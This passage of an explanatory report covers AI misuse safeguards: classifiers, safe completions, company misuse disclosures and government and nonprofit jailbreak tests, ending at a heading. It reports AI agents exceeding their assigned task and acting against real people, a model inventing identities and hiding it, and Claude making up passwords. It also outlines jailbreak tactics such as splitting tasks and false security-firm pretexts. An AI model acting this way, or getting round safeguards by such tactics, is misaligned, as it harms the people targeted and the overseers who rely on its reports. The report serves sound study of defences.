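Further attacks exposed a weakness in checking prompts and replies separately. An attacker could scatter a request through harmless-looking material, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two filters with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt. In tests with human attackers, this cut the rate of serious vulnerabilities by more than half, but it required about 50% more computation than the two filters.

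They then greatly reduced the computation the system needed by scrutinising some conversations more than others. While a model writes, it produces large sets of internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results to give a score for harmfulness. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the activations. The researchers estimate that a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

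The probe checks all traffic and sends the most suspicious 5.5% or so to the exchange classifier. The system then combines their scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The combination works better than either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. A false alarm from the probe now leads to a closer check instead of a refusal.

Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens during training so that one odd word wouldn't set it off. They also gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. Without this weighting, the probe would learn to flag the harmless opening sentences of conversations that later turned dangerous.

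| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

In about 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, no one found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight test questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Anthropic estimates that the filter adds roughly 1% to computing, which gives a company little financial reason to leave it off. The improvement in robustness over the old design looks real, but the three newer versions are hard to rank based on counts of one, two and five discoveries.

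Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38% rate in the 2025 paper. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured their own implementation of the older design on real traffic, it refused only 0.073% of requests, which would make the drop about a third. At 10 million requests a day, the new rate would still produce 5,000 refusals, some of which may be correct.

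The absence of a universal jailbreak in a bounty programme is also weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds. No participant found one for the two-stage version either, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute has since developed a fully automated method that found universal jailbreaks for both Constitutional Classifiers and one of OpenAI's classifiers.

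### Safe completions

OpenAI has tried to reduce over-refusal by changing what the model says when it can't give a full answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) showed why choosing only between answering and refusing works badly. OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details when asked how to ignite fireworks by remote control, but refused when asked for the same information in more suspicious words. Training had made the model's refusals depend on how the user sounded, and an attacker can easily sound innocent.

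OpenAI trained GPT-5 to respond according to how dangerous its answer would be. It can answer fully, give general guidance without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest something safer. For example, it may describe in broad terms how thieves steal cars but not provide a working method. If the user announces a plan to hurt someone, it should refuse to give even general guidance.

During training, each reply gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. A detailed but dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A curt refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. If a refusal with useful alternatives scores 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, its reward is 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it.

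To isolate the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with each method. The new method made answers to dual-use questions safer and somewhat more helpful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, it matched the older method on safety and raised helpfulness by about half a point on a four-point scale. Human reviewers also compared 2,000 pairs of replies about illegal behaviour. They found the new model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the old model's 30%. They rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, and 87% of the old model's.

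The largest gain, more than one point, was in helpfulness on malicious requests, partly because the scale gives a flat refusal the lowest possible score. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity, although the researchers thought these extra failures were probably less serious.

Safe completions address a different problem from Constitutional Classifiers. OpenAI tested safe completions mainly on ordinary ChatGPT prompts, not against people paid to spend weeks looking for a universal jailbreak. A patient attacker might also collect several harmless overviews and try to fill in the gaps. Safe completions therefore serve honest users well and limit the damage from common mistakes, but they are a poor substitute for a dedicated weapons filter. Other researchers have kept refusals and tried to improve them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activations so that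 the model still declines but explains why and offers constructive alternatives.

### Tiered access

A filter that processes only the conversation cannot identify the user, which matters most for dual-use questions. Knight and colleagues left offensive cyber operations out of FORTRESS partly because they could not cleanly separate the legitimate uses from the harmful ones.

Anthropic planned tiered access for vetted partners under ASL-3, and OpenAI offers it to security professionals. Tiered access gives the company more information about the user. In principle, a vaccine laboratory could prove who it is and get answers that the public version blocks. The company could then keep the public filter strict without losing its most valuable scientific customers.

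Vetting suits large institutions best. A student, an independent researcher or the only technician at a small hospital may have an equally good reason to ask but less paperwork to prove it. Vetting also makes an approved account worth stealing, so the company still has to monitor how people use it.

Refusing these people can also make everyone less safe. Knight and colleagues warned that over-refusal could obstruct tools meant to reduce the same dangers that safeguards address. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's limits burden people who fix security flaws, but kept the limits anyway.

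## What do reports of criminal and state misuse show about the need for safeguards?

Companies often defend their safeguards by pointing to criminals and government agents who have misused their models. OpenAI has published reports on such cases since February 2024, and Anthropic and Google publish similar ones. The reports show that misuse is real and that attackers now hand long stretches of work to AI. They provide much less evidence about how common misuse is or how much harm safeguards prevent. Many of the requests looked harmless individually, so companies had to monitor accounts as well as train models to refuse.

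### From translation to hacking

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used the models for fairly ordinary tasks, which OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) lists as translating technical papers, fixing code, looking up public information and drafting phishing emails. OpenAI thought its models gave hackers only "limited, incremental" help beyond existing tools. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) reported no particularly new kind of attack, and noted that a model had refused to help one of the Chinese groups write code that looked malicious.

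By 2025 the cases were more serious. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programmers. It also described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. People still closely directed the work in the extortion case, but in November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign that ran mostly without close human direction.

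A second report with the same title, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covered cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Russian-speaking spies had AI agents test their malware against antivirus products and rebuild it until it was no longer detected. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write rocket guidance software, test-fired a rocket, and asked Claude within hours why it had failed.

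Google Threat Intelligence Group reached a similar view in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November. The group had found a system that, without human involvement, studied software updates to work out which flaws they fixed, then attacked websites that had not yet installed them (NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*). John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said attackers were mostly still exploiting known flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale (Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*). Anthropic likewise found that none of its hacking cases depended on an entirely new technique. AI has mainly reduced the labour an attack requires.

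### Three cases

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a group used Claude Code to target about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes with high confidence that it worked for the Chinese state. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work, including finding weaknesses, testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data. It also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up passwords, so the attackers had to check its work.

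The group got past Claude's refusals by claiming to work for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences. It also divided the attack into small tasks that seemed innocent on their own. The sustained activity led Anthropic to detect the operation in mid-September 2025. Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

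The second case hardly triggered the safeguards. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps that promised human matches, but Claude wrote for about three-quarters of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The studio also hired real people to make video calls to make users less suspicious.

Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. The studio did not need a jailbreak, because its instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Most of its accounts came through Chinese resellers, which Anthropic's checks for account abuse often catch. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with Apple, Google and the AI companies whose models the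 studio also used. Stronger refusals would have been a poor remedy because they would mostly have blocked legitimate role-play.

The third case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The platform's developer had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

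Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks and warned the other AI companies affected, but the operator was back within days. Claude then wrote much of the code for sending biology questions to more permissive models, because the developer described the task as reducing over-refusal. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, and research of this kind can also help develop vaccines. The case is therefore better evidence that determined users can get around a company's controls than that anyone was building a weapon.

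### Monitoring, bans and shared information

These cases show why companies also apply safeguards to whole accounts. A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can miss a plan spread over fifty, but an investigator can connect them. For example, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spyware, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent once the user split the work into smaller sessions.

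Account monitoring can also start from who the user is. In 2024, Microsoft was already tracking more than 300 hacking groups and knew some of the computer infrastructure they used. It passed information about activity from that infrastructure to OpenAI, which closed the accounts. This method can catch even a spy who asks only for translations. Other leads come from automated filters. Anthropic used both filters and investigators to find 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

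Companies need to share what they find because attackers often use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described operations, apparently from China, that had also used or tried to use another American laboratory's models. Microsoft promised in 2024 to notify other AI providers when it caught someone misusing their services. Outsiders also help companies find misuse, as when a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian mercenaries, led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic.

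A ban is easy to evade if new accounts are cheap. It is also the wrong response if the attacker is using a stolen API key, because the ban would fall on the victim. An API key is a code that lets software use a model at the key owner's expense. One French-speaking activist used stolen keys in a month-long hacking campaign and broke into at least 14 organisations, mostly connected to European politics. NTN24 reported that in some of the thefts Google's investigators handled, the victim's bill grew by more than $100,000 in a day.

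Companies have responded by making new accounts harder to get. OpenAI blocked new registrations by a Cambodian scam network after banning its existing accounts, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Anthropic can demand proof of identity from suspicious accounts and ban those that fail to provide it. It also argues that it must retain some data to detect biological misuse, because the chikungunya platform had used a service that kept no conversation records. Honest customers with confidential work have good reasons to want such a service, and this monitoring reduces their privacy somewhat.

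### How far can outsiders trust the reports?

Developers choose which cases to publish, and they have commercial reasons to make the danger look either small or large. In 2024, OpenAI had an interest in reassuring people that ChatGPT was of little use to hackers. A year later, Anthropic wrote that AI agents could do the work of "entire teams of experienced hackers", a frightening claim that also promotes the technology it sells. It also recommended that security teams use AI for defence.

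Outside researchers questioned the evidence for GTG-1002. Anthropic named no victims and published no evidence for attributing the campaign to China. It also gave no technical details, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other security teams could have checked against their own records. It inferred Claude's share of the work from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but did not release the data. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its web summary from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

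Anthropic's reporting can reasonably be defended. Victims often want to stay anonymous, and Anthropic says it shared information with the authorities and affected organisations. It also disclosed facts that a pure advertisement would have omitted, including that its safeguards had failed and that Claude had made up passwords. Its September 2026 report gave internet addresses and other technical details for several groups. Even so, The National (2026) quoted an unnamed X user who complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified".

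Google later discovered an automated attack system through its own investigation, which makes Anthropic's general account more believable. But the discovery cannot confirm who was behind GTG-1002 or that Claude did 80% of the work. Google isn't disinterested either, since it suggests its own models as part of the defence.

Even accurate reports give a distorted picture of overall misuse. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable, not as typical, and companies can't report attackers they didn't detect. A serious operation may also depend little on AI. In October 2026, OpenAI gave a Russian propaganda campaign the second-highest rating on an impact scale, the highest it had given any operation it disrupted, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. But the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their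 superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of the work, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Better refusals would probably have done little to stop that campaign.

### Did the reports lead to new work?

Judging by their dates, the reports seem to have mostly supported plans the companies already had. OpenAI's first report mentions an existing intelligence and investigations team, so the company can't have created the team because of the report. OpenAI linked its information sharing to the voluntary commitments of 2023, and Microsoft said its safeguards aligned with President Biden's executive order. These statements are some evidence of political influence, though both companies also had an interest in appearing cooperative.

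Some people who already worried about AI saw the first disclosure as confirmation. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, an Effective Altruism Forum post published under OpenAI's title, called the disclosure "very tangible evidence" of risks that AI safety researchers had raised.

Anthropic's record is similar. It released Claude Opus 4 with stricter biological safeguards in May 2025, three months before the extortion report. In 2026 it concluded from its biological cases that only trusted users should have access to the most advanced biological abilities. But its first safety framework, published in September 2023, had already listed tiered access for vetted users.

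There is stronger evidence that individual incidents led to particular changes. Anthropic says GTG-1002 prompted it to improve its existing cyber classifiers and work on early detection. It also used its analysis of the 832 banned accounts to update its classifiers. In both cases, the work matches the failure the company had found. But Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 gives no budget or staff numbers for these changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the company spent more or moved people from other work.

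Misuse may also influence a company's safeguards more than publicity does. A company learns of an attack weeks or months before the public does, and it can start repairs at once. Publication probably has more effect on other companies and on governments, which would otherwise not know about the case.

### Switching to open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where its developer cannot monitor conversations or ban users. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. Critics of safeguards on closed models, such as Claude and ChatGPT, argue that serious attackers will switch to open-weight models and that the restrictions will mainly burden honest people.

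Some attackers already combine commercial models with models run locally or on internal networks. The automated system that Google found could connect to both leading commercial models and models running locally. A Chinese defence researcher who used Claude to write software for attacking air defences also connected it to a model on an internal network.

The better the alternative, the more this weakens the case for safeguards. Suppose a closed model would save an attacker ten weeks and an open-weight model would save eight. A perfect safeguard on the closed model would then delay the attacker by only two weeks. For phishing emails, which even weak models can write, the difference may be close to zero. It is largest for difficult tasks that the best closed models do much better than open-weight models.

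Attackers' behaviour suggests that they still see a difference between models. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. A researcher who wanted help adapting bird flu to mammals spent weeks with Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic estimated that the researcher got much less help as a result. API key theft is weaker evidence, because stolen keys also provide free computing and disguise the attacker.

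Safeguards also lose value if another closed model is nearly as good but less strict. Anthropic says the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model instead. A company that strengthens its safeguards may therefore achieve little unless its rivals do the same.

Developers could also narrow the gap between closed and open-weight models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic says that Alibaba collected more than 151 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose between May and July 2026. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI traced part of a similar campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI and warned that a copy may not keep the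 original's safeguards. Both companies also have commercial reasons to object to copying, but the concern is plausible because some of the Chinese developers they name release open-weight models. If those models catch up, a safeguard on a closed model only delays misuse of a given ability. The delay can still be useful if defenders use it to fix the flaws that the model can find.

Switching also makes defenders' work harder, because a company can't investigate conversations it never sees. Darren Linvill, who studies online propaganda at Clemson University, told KJZZ that the Russians' use of ChatGPT as a shortcut had "helped get them caught". If they had written their reports with a model on their own computers, OpenAI would have had no conversations to investigate.

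## What did government and independent testers find when they attacked the safeguards?

Outside testers have beaten the safeguards on most of the models they attacked, but the work took anywhere from ten minutes to many hours. A British government institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, while an American nonprofit found none for two of the four leading models it attacked in July 2026. The results differ mostly because the testers put in different amounts of effort and defined success differently.

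### Who tests, and with what access?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began as a taskforce on advanced AI that the British government set up in 2023. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and took its present name in February 2025. Over time it built a dedicated team to attack companies' safeguards. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 leading models, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

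Companies often give AISI their models before release, but they do so voluntarily. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains that AISI is part of the government's science department, not a regulator, and cannot approve or ban a model. AISI's staff remove many of the public version's restrictions when they test what a model can do, but leave them on and pose as attackers when they test the safeguards.

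Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI also depends on voluntary agreements with developers. It has tested Claude Fable 5, the Anthropic model at the centre of a 2026 dispute over a jailbreak.

Voluntary access lets government staff study a model while its developer can still change it. But a company can withdraw its cooperation, which gives the testers a reason not to embarrass it. AISI shared most of its results only with governments and companies until December 2025, and its main public report on safeguards does not name the models whose safeguards AISI broke.

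### Measuring safeguards by expert time

AISI measures a safeguard's strength by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

Measuring how long a tester takes to break a safeguard is sensible if every safeguard can eventually be beaten, because it shows how much work an attacker would have to do. But the result depends on the tester as well as the model. Someone who already knows a published jailbreak may need only minutes, while an equally skilled person who hasn't seen it may need days. A program that searches for jailbreaks automatically can also save an expert hours of work, even if the model's safeguards have not changed, and the measure excludes the cost of writing and running that program.

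The time it takes to break a model also depends on luck, so a single test gives only a rough idea of the model's strength. Suppose a model takes seven hours to break on average, and the attacker is equally likely to succeed in any hour. About one attempt in seven would then succeed within the first hour, and about one in seven would take more than 14 hours.

The time experts need to break the safeguards is also a poor measure of harm because, as AISI acknowledges, a model that complies may still give a wrong answer or one that a novice could not use.

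### The 2025 trends report

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they attacked. The British government published the report, AISI's first public overview of its testing, on 18 December 2025, according to the government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

Its best-known result compares tests of two leading models, released six months apart, on biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended topics. An expert broke the first model in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expected a novice to take far longer.

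Luck alone is unlikely to explain such a large improvement. It also came after several companies introduced stronger defences, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and an OpenAI method that trains models to reason about safety rules before they answer. But the comparison involves only two models, and AISI does not say whether the same company made both. It shows that much better protection was possible, but it does not establish a 40-fold improvement across the industry.

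In fact, protection was very uneven:

- **Developers.** Some recent models fell to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours.
- **Topics.** Jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biology. Models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.
- **Access.** Open-weight models were especially hard to protect, partly because a developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

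More capable models were not much harder to attack. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. This supports Wei and colleagues' argument that making models larger would not be enough to stop such attacks. AISI concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

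### AISI's work in 2026

The automated method AISI used to beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers makes expert time harder to interpret, because a later tester with the same program could start far ahead of an expert working by hand in 2025.

AISI also measured how long safeguards on a closed model can keep a hacking ability from becoming widely available. It found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. This suggests that safeguards are giving defenders less time than before.

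Some of AISI's most publicised findings that year concerned misalignment rather than jailbreaks. Eastern Eye reported that Anthropic's Mythos model invented identities during a test and tried to hide what it had done, without being told to do so. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents with internet access had gone well beyond their assigned task in one of its own cyber evaluations and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet controls and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of the work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

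### GAO's covert test

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested four chatbots without telling their developers. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to find out how people could misuse commercial AI. In spring 2026, its investigators chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which were among the most widely used American chatbots. They randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bombing meant to kill many people and two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid.

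GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reported in November 2026 that all four chatbots provided information that could help someone carry out the attack, each in under 12 hours. Every chatbot's safeguards responded at some point, but the investigators got round them by using common techniques and asking until they had the information they wanted. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), one company told GAO that about a third of its chatbot's replies to more than 300 prompts were harmless answers, a third were refusals and the rest steered the user towards something safer.

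The companies also had chances to notice the investigators' accounts. One suspended an investigator's account, but only after the test had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat history, but GAO could not tell whether a safeguard or a software error was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

GAO checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander, and judged them largely viable. The plans contained mistakes, such as inaccurate maps and an attack date that did not match any scheduled event. The investigators did not test every instruction.

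GAO's test is strong evidence that a determined person could get past the safeguards on ordinary consumer products, since one success per chatbot is enough for that. The test cannot show how often such attempts succeed, because GAO tested each chatbot only once.

GAO labelled the chatbots A to D and did not reveal which company's product gave which plan, so readers cannot tell whether Claude, for example, helped with the bombing or the attack on the grid. Even with the names, readers could not rank the chatbots, because they faced different scenarios. GAO agreed with Anthropic on this point, and also agreed that there were too few trials for statistical significance, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

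The exact products tested are also unclear. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. "The GPT-5 series" covers several models, so outsiders can't be sure which version or which set of safeguards the investigators tested.

The largest gap concerns uplift, or how much the chatbots helped beyond what the investigators could have done without them. GAO said the information was not new, but that the chatbots had turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Anthropic objected that nobody had tried the same task without a chatbot. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring the time saved was outside its scope. The investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, and OpenAI asked GAO to clarify which details had come from ChatGPT.

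AISI's trends report made this kind of comparison for a different task, writing a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Non-experts with leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol compared with people who had only the internet (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9). GAO's test had no similar control group, so it shows that safeguards failed but not how much the failures would have helped a terrorist.

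### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, published a ranking that names the models. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) attacked four flagship models through services that developers sell to programmers, so they did not need special access.

The testers used 360 harmful requests, called "attacker goals," divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half asked for specific technical information that was dangerous whatever the user's stated intention, and two outside experts reviewed each of these requests. The other half were less technical but more openly malicious.

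The team then collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online communities. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 random combinations, along with 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together. To save money, it tested them in three stages:

1. Each combination faced eight goals per topic and had to succeed on at least four.
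2. The survivors faced 24 new goals on that topic and had to succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining combinations faced all 72 goals on the topic. FAR.AI called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75%, or 54 of them.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the lower limit on cost for the two models that held out.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
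|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI, also known as xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance. Over three-quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5 for at least one topic. FAR.AI also tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreaks for them either.

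The dollar figures are less reliable. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they leave out the cost of building it. They are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit, because a random sample can miss working jailbreaks. If one combination in 500 worked on Claude Fable 5, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss them all about 14% of the time. The expert's 500 combinations also failed, which makes such a high rate less likely, but neither result rules out rarer jailbreaks.

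An automated grader classified the attacks as successes or failures. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 responses and found that the grader had wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. The true number of universal jailbreaks is therefore probably higher than the number counted.

The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. The zero is weaker evidence of good biological safeguards than it appears, because the grader missed about a third of real successes in biology. If it missed a third for every attack, even a jailbreak that worked on all 72 goals would score only 67%, too low to count as universal. The misses can't have been that evenly spread, since ten jailbreaks did pass on Grok 4.3, but they may still have hidden some on Grok 4.5. On the other four topics, Grok 4.5 did no better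 than Grok 4.3, or did worse.

### Why the results differ

FAR.AI used only "static" attacks, which do not change in response to the model. It excluded methods that revise prompts based on the results, because running them on every goal would have cost too much. AISI's automated method works this way, and its experts can also spend hours learning by hand how a particular system behaves. So a model could well resist all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations and still fall to AISI's attacks. Timm and colleagues present their test as a minimum standard and warn that passing it does not make a model secure.

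GAO's result is harder to reconcile with FAR.AI's, because both tests covered explosives and GAO got attack plans from Claude and ChatGPT as well as the other two. However, GAO tested consumer products in the spring, while FAR.AI tested newer models in July. FAR.AI also required one technique to work on 54 of 72 requests, whereas GAO's investigators needed only a single plan. They could change technique between questions, return to a refused question later and fill gaps from other sources.

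A bombing or an attack on a substation may also require far fewer reliable answers than the long weapons projects that Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop. A model that is well protected against universal jailbreaks can therefore still give dangerous help to someone who has 12 hours to spend.

### Did developers fix what the testers found?

AISI's work offers the best evidence of repairs, though most of that evidence is indirect. Part of the institute's job is to find weaknesses and help companies fix them, and the strongest biological safeguards improved greatly while it was testing them. But by then, companies' own safety frameworks already required stronger biological safeguards. AISI rarely links specific findings to specific repairs in public, so outsiders cannot separate its influence from that of the frameworks.

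FAR.AI gave companies an unredacted version of its report before publication so they could improve their safeguards. FAR.AI argues that Google and SpaceXAI could close the gaps with methods their competitors already use and have described publicly. FAR.AI tested both Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 before it published anything, so the change between them can't show how SpaceXAI responded. It plans to test new models as they appear, which should eventually show whether the two companies acted.

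All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the spring. OpenAI gave the most detail. It took the requests that had produced 325 ChatGPT responses and reran them on GPT-6 Astra, which it said generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. It also said that Astra refused the prompts behind the three responses it thought had broken its policies. GAO did not verify this. Old prompts are also an easy test, because a model that refuses them may still answer reworded versions, as GPT-3.5 did in 2023.

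SpaceXAI said it had improved every layer of its technology, including Grok's ability to recognise a hidden criminal purpose. It also told GAO that it moderates paid American accounts, the kind the investigators used, differently because it considers them less risky. That assumption is questionable if an attacker can buy a subscription.

Anthropic also described additional protections, but in October it was still asking GAO for enough detail to reproduce the results, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. GAO had left its prompts out of the public report to prevent copying, and shared its findings with the companies on request, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). A company cannot confirm that it has fixed a specific failure until it can reproduce it, though it can still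 strengthen its safeguards in general.

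## Why was Claude Fable 5 taken offline over a jailbreak, and what followed?

On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because it feared that attackers could jailbreak them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new safety classifier aimed at the technique that had prompted the order. It is hard to tell how dangerous that technique was, because most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. As a result of the episode, Anthropic promised the government more access to its models before release, and AI companies began drafting a common scale for grading jailbreaks.

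### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber defence programme. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had applied to any model. In the month before launch, the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards.

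Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, found a way past those safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government learned of Amazon's report and sent Anthropic a directive on the afternoon of 12 June, three days after the release.

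The directive used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology. It applied to foreign nationals both inside the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

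Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. On 26 June, the government let a limited set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The group included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after it went offline.

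Anthropic and the administration were already on bad terms. Earlier in 2026, the Department of Defense had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove does not claim that this dispute led to the directive, but he cites a Politico report that the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted. If those requests came before the directive, Anthropic had more warning than its public statements suggest.

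### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

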